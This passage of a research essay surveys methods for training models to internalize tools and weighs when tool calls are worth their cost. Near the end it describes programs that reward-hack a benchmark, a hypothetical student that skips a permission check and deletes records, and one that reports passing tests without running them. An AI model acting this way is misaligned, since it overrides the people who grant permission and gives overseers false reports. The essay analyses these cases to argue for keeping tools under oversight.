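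The schema terms also matter to a developer who switches a tool off. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL scored 5.8 points lower when the prompt described the tool but calls to it were blocked than when the prompt didn't mention the tool, and Qwen3-VL scored 13.0 points lower. A test that only blocks the calls can therefore make a model look more dependent on its tool than it is.

### Rewriting tool traces as reasoning

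To internalize a tool on purpose, a developer can rewrite its recorded work as ordinary reasoning and train the student on that, which is target (b) from the currency example. Hu, Stretcu and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Program Distillation*, did this for questions about images, such as how many yellow buses a photograph shows. They prepared the training data in four steps:

1. PaLM 2, a Google language model, writes five candidate programs for a question. The programs can call an object detector, a depth estimator, an image-reading model and, for outside knowledge, PaLM 2 itself.
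2. An interpreter runs the programs and records every call and result.
3. A filter keeps one program whose result matches the human answer. If no program passes, the student trains on the answer alone.
4. PaLM 2 rewrites the record of that program as a short explanation in prose, following 20 handwritten examples.

For the buses, the explanation says where each bus is, whether it is yellow and how many yellow ones there are. The student then learns two things from each image i and question q, a short answer y and the explanation r′:

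L = −log p(y | i, q, instruction to answer briefly) − log p(r′ | i, q, instruction to explain)

Hu and colleagues average each term over its length, so the longer explanation doesn't dominate. At deployment, the student can give the short answer without running a program or writing the explanation.

Hu and colleagues trained the 55-billion-parameter model PaLI-X on the same images, questions and answers, with and without the rewritten traces. The traces helped a little, raising its score on nine of ten measures by 0.3 to 1.6 points and lowering it by 0.1 on the tenth. The largest of these gains was on questions about relations between objects. The difference was larger on a test on hateful internet memes, where fine-tuning on 8,500 yes-or-no labels gave 77.6 percent accuracy and adding the explanations raised this to 80.8 percent.

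The student was also considerably more accurate than the programs that produced its training data. Internalization may not explain all of that difference, because the student had advantages that the programs lacked. It learned from human answers even when all five programs failed, and the filter had removed programs that gave wrong answers. PaLI-X had also been one of the programs' tools, so the student could already do part of their work before training.

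The method shares target (b)'s weakness with information-bound results. To name the inventor of a musical instrument in a picture, a program can query PaLM 2, but the student has to produce the name from its own weights. A 5-billion-parameter student trained in the same way trailed the best earlier model on such questions, and Hu and colleagues suspect that its language component was too small to hold the necessary knowledge. Of the larger student's explanations that human raters reviewed, 87.2 percent were free of factual errors. The rest contained false statements in the same form as the true ones, and readers had no tool result to check them against.

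### Removing written steps gradually

A student trained on rewritten traces can still need the written steps to answer well. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, developed a way to remove them. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) It is a version of the implicit chain-of-thought training that Bai and colleagues later used to teach a small network to multiply. The student first learns to write all the steps z₁, …, zₘ and the answer y to a question x. Training then removes s steps from the beginning and gradually increases s:

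L = −log p(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

Here a step is a single token. For 384 × 19, the targets could change as follows, if each digit and sign counts as one token. (Deng and colleagues write the digits in reverse order.)

| Tokens removed | What the student writes after "384 × 19 =" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3456 + 3840 = 7296 |
| 4 | + 3840 = 7296 |
| 7 | 40 = 7296 |
| 9 | 7296 |

At the second stage, the student no longer writes 3456 but still needs it for the sum, so it has to compute the number internally. Removing tokens from the end worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the network can spread the early steps over all the positions of the question, but has little room to spread the last steps because they depend on earlier ones.

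They trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, to multiply numbers of equal length. The table gives the percentage of products the model got exactly right.

| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps gradually removed | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| Steps kept and written out | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

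On nine-digit numbers, the model that didn't write out steps was about 11 times as fast as the one that did. It compares less favorably with a calculator, which is also fast and makes no errors.

The training was fragile. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the data, and removing 16 made training fail on seven-digit numbers. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random starting point, and one of them never learned the task. On eleven-digit numbers, the model still needed some of the written steps. With the rest removed, it got over 70 percent right at four times the speed of full written reasoning. Training also takes longer on longer numbers, because the written steps grow from 46 tokens for four digits to 246 for nine.

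On the school math problems of GSM8K, the method recovered only part of what written reasoning contributed.

| Training | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | Phi-3 3.8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 13 | 17 | 28 | 38 |
| Steps gradually removed | 30 | 35 | 31 | 51 |
| Steps kept and written out | 41 | 44 | 74 | 68 |

Phi-3 scored highest of the four models when it wrote out its steps, but it kept almost none of that advantage without them. These models are old and small, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. Still, the result suggests that a model's skill at written reasoning is a poor predictor of how much of that reasoning it can internalize.

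Researchers disagree about why multiplication needs such special training. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the standard training objective, which doesn't encourage a transformer to connect digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes it to the practice of writing numbers on one line. If the products of digit pairs are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This is a strong argument about multiplication, but it offers little help to someone training a language model, which reads its input as one line of text. Attaching the 321-parameter network to a language model would also mean keeping a tool, since the network is close to a calculator.

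Training can also gradually remove text that the student reads. Shemla and colleagues describe SKILLO, a method that gives an agent written descriptions of skills during reinforcement learning and withdraws them until the agent works without looking them up. The next step is to withdraw tool-call results in the same way.

### Tool-to-Self

*Tool-to-Self*, the method of Cui and colleagues, does this with three visual tools: one recognizes text, one converts charts into tables, and one locates objects and crops the image around them. The student is Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Suppose the image is a photographed invoice, the question asks for the total, and the correct answer is 7,296 euros. Training proceeds in six steps:

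1. Cui and colleagues collect questions that a tool's result repairs, as they did for the encoder-view probe. The invoice qualifies if the student first reads 7,286 and corrects itself after seeing the tool's 7,296.
2. They apply the probe, and if it finds a question information-bound, they raise the image's resolution or drop the question.
3. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, arranges the selected material into trajectories with reasoning, calls and the tools' real results. The student trains on about 10,000 of them with the two-part loss described earlier, in which the observations have a weight of 0.1. It thus learns to make the call and also to predict 7,296 as its result.
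4. Reinforcement learning begins with every call running normally. The probability that the host program executes a call then falls steadily and reaches zero after 500 of 600 rounds. Whenever the program withholds a result, the student has to write the observation itself and continue from there.
5. The real tool still runs where the student can't see its output. The student's reward is R = R_answer + 0.5 · R_obs, where R_answer depends on whether the final answer is correct and R_obs is the average similarity between the observations it wrote and the hidden real ones.
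6. On-policy self-distillation compares the student with a copy of itself that has seen the real observations.

The reward in step 5 gives the student useful feedback even when its final answer is wrong. It can also give too much credit for a nearly correct observation. If the similarity measure counted matching digits, 7,286 would earn three quarters of the reward for the observation, even though it would be useless for bookkeeping.

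The last step teaches the student how to continue after an observation. Let x be the image and question, h the text that the student has written so far and O the real tool results. The loss averages

D( p(· | x, h, O) ‖ p(· | x, h) )

over the parts of the trajectory in which the student had to supply the results itself. D measures how far apart the two probability distributions for the next token are, and training adjusts only the second. If the student is about to write "The total is", the copy that has seen the tool's result expects 7,296 next, and training moves the student toward that expectation. In the on-policy distillation described earlier, a separate teacher judged the student's text. Here the teacher is the same network, and its only advantage is having seen O. Cui and colleagues skip trajectories in which even this copy gets the answer wrong.

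The trained student completed 13 benchmarks without using any tools. The control in this table started from the same trained checkpoint and received ordinary reinforcement learning without tools. The last column gives the best score among five other models that use visual tools.

| Benchmark | Untrained model | Control | Tool-to-Self | Best tool-using model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 87.6 | 87.9 | 89.8 | 86.9 |
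| ChartQA (charts) | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| OCRBench (text recognition) | 69.7 | 75.1 | 81.2 | 88.2 |
| V* (small details) | 78.5 | 73.3 | 85.2 | 88.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K (large images) | 72.5 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 77.9 |
| MathVision (math with figures) | 22.7 | 23.7 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| GQA (relations between objects) | 51.5 | 53.7 | 58.0 | 55.2 |

Across all 13 tests, the student beat the best tool-using model on eight, tied on one and lost on four. Three of the four losses, shown in the table, were on tests of small text or fine detail, where a tool's results are more likely to be information-bound. The student's largest gain over the control, 11.9 points on V*, is somewhat misleading because the control scored 5.2 points below the untrained model.

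The five tool-using models also had different training data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of removing the student's own tools. That would require a comparison, missing here, with a model that was trained on the same questions but still calls the three tools.

Cui and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method. The average in this table covers 11 of the benchmarks. The last column shows the similarity between the student's observations and the real ones late in training.

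| Variant | Average score | Internalization rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.3 | 0.42 | 0.783 |
| No observation loss in step 3 | 71.5 | 0.18 | 0.486 |
| No reward for similar observations | 73.0 | 0.30 | 0.618 |
| No self-distillation | 73.6 | 0.35 | 0.721 |
| Neither of these two | 72.1 | 0.16 | 0.552 |
| All calls cut off at round 250 | 72.5 | 0.27 | 0.665 |
| A cost for each tool call | 71.9 | 0.13 | – |
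| Control | 70.8 | – | – |

The observation loss in step 3 largely determined whether the student internalized the tools. When the loss mask excluded tool results, the student learned to call the tools but got little practice at predicting what they would return, and the later stages couldn't make up for this.

Penalizing the student for each tool call produced the lowest internalization rate. The penalty discourages calls but gives the student no information about what the tool would have returned.

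Cui and colleagues report that the student answers 3.6 times as fast without tools as with them, though the main text doesn't give the underlying timings. The student saves time because it doesn't have to run the tools or process the images they return. It still tends to write tool requests after training, apparently because they help it specify what to look for. When the researchers switched off the tools and removed the instructions about them from the prompt, average accuracy fell by less than 1.6 percent in relative terms. They could avoid this loss by leaving the instructions in, whereas the untrained models in the crop-and-zoom research did worse with a description of a tool they couldn't use.

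They also used a *pass@k* test, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is right. If training had only made the student more likely to give answers it could already find, the untrained model should catch up when given many attempts. On three benchmarks, it was still behind after 256 attempts, and on MathVision the gap widened. This is fairly good evidence that the student gained new abilities, but it doesn't show that they came from the tools. The student also learned from trajectories arranged by a 235-billion-parameter model, which could have given it those abilities. A pass@k test comparing the student with the control would be more informative.

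### Searching without a search engine

In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to take the search engine away from text models. Their student writes a search query, writes the search results itself, and then uses them to answer. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and, to a lesser degree, the right format. Unlike Tool-to-Self, the method never compares the invented results with real ones.

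The training questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over six question sets. When a method started from two versions of a model, the table gives the better result.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to reason in steps, no training | 20.7 | 25.0 |
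| Reinforcement learning on ordinary reasoning | 26.5 | 38.6 |
| Search-R1, which uses a search engine | 32.6 | 40.4 |
| ZeroSearch, which uses a search engine | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| SSRL, no search engine | 35.2 | 43.1 |

A model that makes up its search results surprisingly does better than one that looks them up, but the test was not ideal for the models that search. Search-R1 had trained with a Wikipedia search and ZeroSearch with a language model that imitates a search engine, and both were tested with Google and at most three passages. The questions also come from collections published between 2017 and 2022 and largely based on Wikipedia, so the models had probably been trained on most of the answers before this training began.

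Fan and colleagues then replaced the invented results with real ones, which still helped three of the four models a good deal. The 3B Llama model improved from 35.2 to 41.9, the 3B Qwen2.5 model from 26.0 to 33.0, and the 7B Qwen2.5 model from 30.2 to 47.9. The 8B Llama model did worse, falling to 41.6 at best.

SSRL mainly teaches a model to recall facts already stored in its weights. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 87.2 percent of the Bamboogle questions correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts, about two and a half times its rate with a single attempt. But the model couldn't identify which of its answers were correct. Taking the most common answer helped very little, because the models often repeated the same wrong answer.

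The two methods also differ in whether they train the student on observations. In Tool-to-Self, the loss on observations was the most valuable part. Fan and colleagues got better results when they masked the invented search results, even though the student had written them. This is probably because Tool-to-Self trains on observations from a real tool. Without that reference, training on an invented result can reinforce a false statement that happened to precede a correct answer.

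Recall doesn't help with questions about recent events. Every model in *Look It Up* (2025) scored zero on them without retrieval, and even the best scored no more than 72 percent with web search.

### How close the tests are to the training data

All of these student models were tested on data similar to their training data. Deng and colleagues trained and tested on numbers of the same length, so a model that multiplies nine-digit numbers may well fail on 384 × 19. The training data for Tool-to-Self included questions from ChartQA and GQA, two of its benchmarks, although Cui and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the GQA test. SSRL trained on two of the six question sets it was tested on.

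Most of the evidence also concerns images or short arithmetic. None of these experiments tests whether a student can replace a general code interpreter on long, unfamiliar programs, or a search engine whose pages keep changing. Even a student that has internalized a calculator may start making mistakes, without any error message, when customers send larger orders. The hidden tool runs in Tool-to-Self suggest a way to catch such mistakes. After switching the tool off for users, a developer could keep running it on a sample of their requests and compare its results with the student's.

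## Students trained to work with and without the tool

A developer who isn't sure that a student has fully internalized a tool can leave the tool connected, as long as the student still uses it well. Tool-to-Self trains its student to work without tool calls. *SpatialCLI* instead uses the same recorded trajectories to train one student both to answer alone and to call tools.

### Call, Learn and Internalize

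The tools are vision models that measure the layout of a scene. One draws boxes around objects, one outlines them, one estimates the distance to a point in meters, and one estimates which way an object faces or how the camera moved between two pictures. To find the teddy bear farthest from the camera, for example, the model using them can outline every bear, compare their distances and then locate the farthest one.

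The method has three stages:

1. **Call.** The developers connect the tools to the model and let it make up to ten calls per question. They don't change its weights.
2. **Learn.** A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, records about 2,000 successful trajectories, and the student learns to imitate them with the observations masked. It then practices on about 10,000 other tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.
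3. **Internalize.** The student records about 42,000 successful trajectories of its own. The developers turn each one into two training examples, one without tools and one with them.

To make the tool-free example, the 397B model rewrites the trajectory as ordinary reasoning, as in target (b). It first goes through the calls one by one and notes what each result adds to the evidence. It doesn't have the correct answer during this step, so it can't adjust the evidence to fit. Then it receives the answer and condenses its notes into a short explanation, with instructions not to introduce new objects or values. The student scored 72.7 percent without tools when trained on these two-step rewrites, and 64.5 percent when the model rewrote the whole trajectory in one pass.

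The other example is the original trajectory with its observations masked. Let x be the image and question, r′ the rewritten reasoning, y the answer, and D the descriptions of the tools, which appear only in the second kind of prompt. With rₖ, cₖ and hₖ as before, the student minimizes

L = −log p(r′, y | x) − λ Σₖ log p(rₖ, cₖ | x, D, hₖ),

where the last round again contains the answer in place of a call. Each of the two parts is an average over its tokens, and λ is 0.5. The prompt works as a switch, because the student learns to answer directly when it lists no tools and to call them when it does.

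These are the scores of Qwen3-VL-8B on the developers' own benchmark, which has 516 questions with six answer choices each.

| Stage | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Call (no training) | 35.3 | 66.5 |
| Learn, after imitation | 41.1 | 86.4 |
| Learn, after reinforcement learning | 40.1 | 91.3 |
| Internalize | 72.7 | 91.3 |

Learning to use the tools raised the score with tools by 25 points and the score without them by only about 5. This fits the masked training target, which gives a student little practice in doing what the tools do. The last stage then raised the score without tools by more than 32 points without lowering the score with them.

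However, the benchmark favors this method. Its developers built the questions using the output of specialist vision models and dropped candidates for which that output was missing or inconsistent, so the remaining questions are ones that such tools handle well. The student's average score over five benchmarks, including this one, rose from 35.7 to 62.9 without tools and reached 73.2 with them. On a task about rearranging objects, the trained student scored slightly lower with tools (48.5) than without (52.3).

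To test whether the student had learned to do the tools' work, the developers asked it to write the tools' output for 1,000 new requests. Its average similarity to the real output rose from 45.6 to 61.6 out of 100 during the last stage. The scoring is lenient, since a student that estimates three meters for a distance of two still gets 61 points. The student clearly learned something from the tools, but its distance estimates are probably too inaccurate to rely on.

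Two larger students, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, reached 76.3 and 75.0 percent without tools. With tools, all three students scored within a point of each other. Apparently, a small model can use these tools about as well as a larger one but internalizes them less well. Working without tools also takes far fewer tokens. The 8B student's answers averaged 274 tokens without tools and 2,480 with them, including the text that the tools returned.

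### Tool use can vanish without practice

The call rates cited at the beginning for variants of this model come from an experiment that changed the last stage's training data. The scores, which show what the variants had learned, come from the developers' benchmark. The call counts come from all five benchmarks, without the ten-call limit.

| Training data | Score without tools | Score with tools | Samples with a call (%) | Calls per sample |
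|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.3 | 66.5 | 99.3 | 2.00 |
| Final answers | 52.7 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Written reasoning and answers | 45.0 | 42.2 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Tool-free examples only | 71.1 | 62.6 | 40.3 | 20.70 |
| Tool-use examples only | 42.2 | 89.0 | 81.0 | 1.28 |
| Both kinds of examples | 72.7 | 91.3 | 81.5 | 1.27 |

Training on final answers made the model better at answering without tools, but it stopped calling tools entirely. With the tools connected, it scored 14 points lower than the original model. A student trained on final answers may never use its tools, even if a developer leaves them connected as a safeguard.

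The variant trained only on tool-free examples still called tools on 40.3 percent of samples, but it could no longer stop calling them and made about 51 calls on each of those samples. Adding the tool-use examples restored controlled calling, and the tool-free score rose slightly.

This is probably because tool-free training makes the model more likely to start answering right after the question, even when the prompt lists tools. Only examples that contain both tool descriptions and calls counteract this. Tool use doesn't always fade at the same rate. With tools, the model scored 40.3 percent after tool-free imitation training and 68.2 percent after tool-free reinforcement learning, although the latter score had started to decline after about 100 steps. Reinforcement learning may do less damage because it trains on text that the model already tends to write.

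A moderate amount of practice is enough. The student scored 89.2 percent with tools at λ = 0.2, and raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 brought no real improvement (91.4 against 91.3). The tool-free score fell to 62.9 percent at λ = 1.5 but barely changed between 0.2 and 1.0, so within that range the student kept both abilities with almost no loss.

### Internalizing the experts and keeping the interpreter

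A student can also internalize one source of help while continuing to call another. In *From Collaboration to Capability*, a small model learned to consult three larger language models, which returned reasoning or Python code, and a local interpreter ran the code. The final training stage used complete successful trajectories and taught the student to write the larger models' reasoning and code itself. Because this stage masked the interpreter's output, the student continued to rely on the interpreter.

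With the larger models connected, the 4-billion-parameter student averaged 46.2 percent on seven sets of competition mathematics problems. Without them, its average dropped to 37.7 percent, and the final stage raised it to 44.2 percent. About half of this recovery came from giving extra weight to the tokens that form the structure of a call, so some of the improvement may come from cleaner calls rather than reasoning learned from the larger models.

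The same researchers trained simpler pairs of students, one with Python and one without. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, solved the same training problems once in words and once with an interpreter, and the students learned from its correct solutions. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. The untrained models had no tools and didn't reason at length before answering.

| Student and test | Untrained | Distilled without Python | Distilled with Python |
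|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics | 6.25 | 11.85 | 15.17 |
| 4B, mathematics | 35.30 | 38.04 | 39.36 |
| 1.7B, GPQA-Diamond | 27.78 | 30.81 | 35.86 |
| 4B, GPQA-Diamond | 43.94 | 42.42 | 43.94 |

In mathematics, using Python raised the smaller student's score by 3.3 points and the larger one's by 1.3. I would not read much into the 1.3-point gain, because some of the problem sets are small and the researchers acknowledge that their results need more random seeds. Finding an approach is often the hard part of competition mathematics, and an interpreter does little for a student that can't find one.

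Longer reasoning helped the small model more than Python did. Without further training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 22.46 percent in mathematics when it could reason at length, well above both distilled students. The researchers also trained two 1.7B students with on-policy distillation. The one without Python scored higher, at 24.82 percent against 22.05, but it reasoned at length and the other didn't, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Python.

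### When a call is worth its cost

A student that can work both ways has to choose between them for each question. The 8B student from *SpatialCLI* hadn't learned to choose well. It called tools on 81.5 percent of samples, about as often as the variant trained only on tool use, even though it was far better than that variant at answering without them. Its tool-use examples came from the model before the last training stage, when it needed tools more, and the student learned to call tools the way that earlier model did.

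Evans and colleagues suggested a fallback for multiplication that makes this choice separately for each problem. The fast process (the student alone) always runs, and the system then decides whether to run the slow one (the tool) too. Developers could run both processes throughout training and train the decision directly, or they could use a *calibrated* fast model and start the slow process when the model's confidence is low. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 98 of every 100 answers it gives with 98 percent confidence are right.

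How low the confidence has to be depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the student's own answer is wrong, q the probability that its answer is wrong after a call, C the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of a call. Answering alone has an expected cost of p·C, and calling has an expected cost of q·C + c. The student should therefore call if

p·C > q·C + c, which is the same as (p − q)·C > c.

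Suppose that correcting a wrong invoice costs as much as 50 calculator calls, and that the answer is always right after a call. Then C = 50, c = 1 and q = 0, and the student should call whenever p exceeds 1/50, or 2 percent. Other values shift the threshold:

| Cost of an error, C | Cost of a call, c | Error rate after a call, q | Call if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0% | 2% |
| 50 | 1 | 3% | 5% |
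| 5 | 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0% | 0.1% |

A student that gets 95 percent of its multiplications right should therefore use the calculator for invoices, unless it can identify the multiplications that it gets wrong less than 2 percent of the time. For today's exchange rate, p is close to 1, so the student should always search.

The error rate q is usually higher than the tool's own error rate, because it includes badly written calls and misread results. It can be higher than p, as the lower score with tools on the rearrangement task suggests. Low confidence alone is also a poor reason to call the tool. If the student has misunderstood what an invoice asks for, p is high, but q is high too, because the student will give the calculator the wrong problem.

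Low thresholds require very good calibration. A developer can't tell from 100 test questions whether the student's error rate is 2 or 4 percent, since the expected number of errors differs by only two. Evans and colleagues cite research that found image-recognition networks were poorly calibrated by default, but that rescaling their scores with one learned number corrected this well. They presented the fallback as a research project and didn't test it.

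### Calling too often and too seldom

Research on when agents actually call tools mostly reports that they call them too often. *SMART* (2025) defines *tool overuse* as excessive reliance on tools when the model could have succeeded with its own knowledge. It found strong overuse in Llama and Mistral models. In some cases, using the tool led the model to a wrong answer when it could have answered correctly alone.

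*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) distinguishes redundant calls, which delegate a trivial task, from irrelevant calls, in which the model attributes to a tool an ability that the tool lacks. Both kinds of call are mistakes under the calling rule because p and q are almost equal. The two values are low for a redundant call and high for an irrelevant one.

But a call can count as overuse and still be the right decision. Suppose a student gets a certain kind of multiplication right 97 percent of the time. With C = 50, c = 1 and q = 0, it should call the calculator every time, even though 97 of 100 calls will turn out to be unnecessary. An overuse rate therefore doesn't show how much an agent wastes unless we also know how serious its errors are.

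*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks of graded difficulty to test models' decisions about whether to call a tool. The arithmetic ranged from 235 × 48 to numbers in the trillions, and the factual questions ranged from the capital of France to invented entities that no model could have learned about. The models often called tools they didn't need. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482.

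Telling the models that tools were expensive made them call tools less, but they often skipped calls they needed. For each call per task that it cut, Qwen3-4B lost 17 points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost none, so stronger models may handle such instructions better. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool reduced the losses on some easy tasks. But it also led the Llama models to announce calls they didn't make, and the larger one's accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 percent.

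Sun and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict whether a model would fail without the tool, using the model's internal state just before it wrote its first token. The classifier's score was how often it ranked a task the model failed above one it solved, so guessing would score 0.5. On new tasks it scored between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model.

They conclude that the models already encode whether they need a tool. The classifier may also have learned to recognize huge numbers, invented names or particular kinds of tasks, which would help less on ordinary questions. But it worked within each level of difficulty, scoring 0.83 to 0.91 on the medium tasks, so it did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones.

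Sun and colleagues use the prediction by beginning the model's reply with a sentence stating that the model either can solve the task directly or needs a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percent. On a separate benchmark with real searches, it cut calls by up to 56 percent without reducing accuracy.

If an agent makes about one call per task, the first result is an improvement only when an error costs less than about 22 calls, because the method saves 0.38·c per task and loses about 0.017·C. At C = 50 and c = 1, the agent would save 0.38 and lose 0.85, so it would be cheaper to let it keep calling too often. A developer can move the classifier's threshold to skip fewer calls, but has to set it by measuring results, because the classifier estimates only p and its score measures how well it ranks tasks, not how well calibrated its estimates are.

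Calling the tool too rarely is the greater risk when a small student lacks the facts. This was the case for Liu and colleagues' student, whose confidence poorly predicted when it could skip a search. Sun and colleagues' classifier scored 0.89 on a model of the same family and size, but it had learned from that model's recorded failures, and invented entities are probably easier to spot than obscure real ones.

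Recorded failures seem a better basis for the decision than the student's own confidence. Developers can collect them by running the student without tools on questions with known answers. They should repeat this after every round of training, because internalizing part of a tool's work lowers p for some questions and leaves it unchanged for others.

### Turning a model's steps into code

Developers can also fix the order of tool calls in advance instead of letting the model choose. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares hand-written programs that do this with agents that chose each call themselves, using the same model and tools. Over 19 kinds of tasks, the programs averaged 64 percent and cost $0.70 per 100 tasks, while the agents averaged 56 percent and cost $1.66. The comparison somewhat favors the programs because the researchers tuned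 them by hand but gave the agents a default prompt.

Some steps in such a program are themselves calls to a language model, which receives only the text it needs for that step. Kumar and colleagues replaced some of them with ordinary Python code. This reverses internalization, since work that a model used to do moves into a tool. They proceed as follows:

1. They collect the inputs and outputs of the model's step from recorded runs.
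2. A strong coding model writes several candidate functions that should produce the same outputs.
3. They run every candidate on the recorded cases, keep the best one and give its failures to the coding model for another attempt.
4. They test the result on cases held back from this process, and use it only if it rarely gives a wrong answer.

The function may also abstain, in which case the original model does the step. In the currency example, a function could extract the quantity and the price from "19 units at 384 euros" and abstain on an order for "a dozen and a half". An order such as "19 units at 384 euros per pair" is dangerous because the function might extract the wrong unit price instead of abstaining. Kumar and colleagues call this an error of commission, and the system can't recover from it.

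This is Evans and colleagues' fallback with code as the fast process and the model as the slow one, so the same rule applies. Here p is the code's error rate when it doesn't abstain, q is the model's error rate, and c is the cost of calling the model. Code has an advantage over a network because a programmer can read the conditions under which the code abstains.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the coding model, 12 steps in 7 of 13 benchmarks passed the checks. But the benchmarks' validation sets had at most 100 examples. A function that makes no mistakes on 100 examples could still have a true error rate of almost 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence), which is above the 2 percent threshold for the invoices.

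Kumar and colleagues also applied the method to whole tasks. For three tasks, the coding models wrote programs that used no language model. One program planned trips between cities with 97 percent accuracy, compared with 21 percent for the hand-written version, and cost almost nothing to run. Another handled all 46 test cases on basketball contract rules correctly.

The researchers describe these programs as a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer didn't intend. The programs extract information by matching fixed patterns in the text and then search for a solution, without using the tools the designer provided. Most worked well on new cases from the same benchmarks, but they could easily fail when a request was worded differently. The code can be inspected, but some programs are hundreds of steps long, and Kumar and colleagues leave the auditing to future research.

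## What it means to preserve the amplified agent's intent

A student can reproduce its teacher's answers without learning its teacher's aim. In the currency example, the agent was trying to convert a price at today's rate, which was 1.10 on the day of the recording. A student that learns to multiply by 1.10 gives the same answer for that day, but it has learned a fixed rate instead of learning to use the current one.

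### Intent, accuracy and agreement with the teacher

*Intent* here means what the amplified agent is trying to achieve for its overseer, including the limits it respects along the way. Christiano uses the word similarly. He calls an AI system intent aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it fails because it lacks skill or knowledge.

Intent therefore differs from accuracy (whether the answer is right) and from agreement (whether it matches what the teacher wrote). Suppose the exchange rate has risen to 1.15 dollars per euro since the recording, so that 19 units at 384 euros each now cost 8,390.40 dollars.

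| What the student does | Agrees with the recorded answer? | Right today? | Keeps the intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up 1.15 and multiplies correctly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Looks up 1.15 and multiplies wrongly | No | No | Yes |
| Uses 1.10 from memory and calls it today's rate | Yes | No | No |
| Uses 1.10 and warns that the rate may be out of date | Yes | No | In part |

If the rate later returns to 1.10, the student in the third row will be right again, but only by luck.

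The difference can also be written down. Let x be the request, w the state of whatever the tool reports on, T(x, w) the teacher's answer, and w₀ the state at the time of the recordings. A student that has internalized the tool answers from x alone. Training pushes its answer S(x) toward

S(x) = T(x, w₀),

which is agreement with the recordings. To preserve the intent, the student also has to act as the teacher would in other states w, or at least recognize that it can't and tell the user. For multiplication, T doesn't depend on w, so a student that has really learned to multiply meets both requirements. For an exchange rate, even perfect agreement with the recordings leaves open what the student will do once w changes.

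Developers have to infer an agent's intent from its behavior, most usefully from what it does when its tool returns a different result.

Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* requires that the faster agent produced by distillation not acquire misaligned aims or lose important aspects of what the overseer values. A student that memorizes the price 1.10 has no hostile aim, but it has lost the overseer's concern that the price be current.

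### Four tools and what a student may learn instead

A calculator is the easy case because the correct answer never changes. If the teacher uses one to multiply 384 by 19, a student that does the multiplication itself has the same goal, and writing 7,286 instead of 7,296 is an ordinary mistake. The student's intent comes into question only if it presents a guess as an exact result, since the teacher used the calculator to avoid guessing.

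Suppose a teacher agent in a hospital looks up drug doses in a register and aims to give the dose currently listed. Throughout the recordings, the register lists 20 milligrams for a certain drug, so a student can fit the data equally well by learning to give the dose listed at training time. If pharmacists later learn of a side effect and change the entry to 10 milligrams, a student that learned the old dose will keep recommending 20.

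The student's fact is stale, and the agent no longer follows the pharmacists, who were supposed to decide the dose. They can still edit the register, but their edits no longer change what the agent does.

Internalizing a permission check is worse. Suppose an office agent must use an access system to check whether an employee may delete a record, and the system approves 98 of every 100 requests in the recordings. If the student is trained to predict these results but can't tell which requests will be denied, it minimizes its loss by giving "approved" a probability of 0.98. If it then always writes the most likely word, it will write "approved" every time. Over 10,000 requests, it will delete about 200 records that it should have left alone.

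Filtering can remove even the two refusals. Developers often keep only trajectories that completed the task, and an agent that is refused permission usually doesn't complete it.

A student that predicted every refusal correctly would still not have preserved the teacher's intent, because the teacher was asking someone with authority to decide. Correctly predicting that this person would say yes is not the same as having their consent. A prediction could also be wrong if the person had recently changed their mind.

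The last case is a coding agent that runs a program's tests after every edit. The edited code determines the result, so the result is computation-bound, and a student could in principle learn to predict it. But the teacher runs the tests to catch mistakes it missed while editing. A student that predicts the result relies on the same understanding of the code that produced the edit, so it will usually predict that the tests pass.

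Suppose 10 of 100 edits contain a bug. If the real tests catch nine of them, one gets through. If the student predicts the test results instead of running the tests, and catches only the two bugs it can recognize by rereading its work, eight get through, each with a report that the tests passed.

### The argument for retaining the tool

The case for continuing to call the tool rests on three claims:

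1. The tool's result does not depend on what the model believes or would like to be true.
2. The call leaves a record of what the model asked and what came back.
3. Errors in an internalized tool leave no such record.

If these claims hold, the tool's output can correct the student's errors, and an overseer can see whether the student used the correction.

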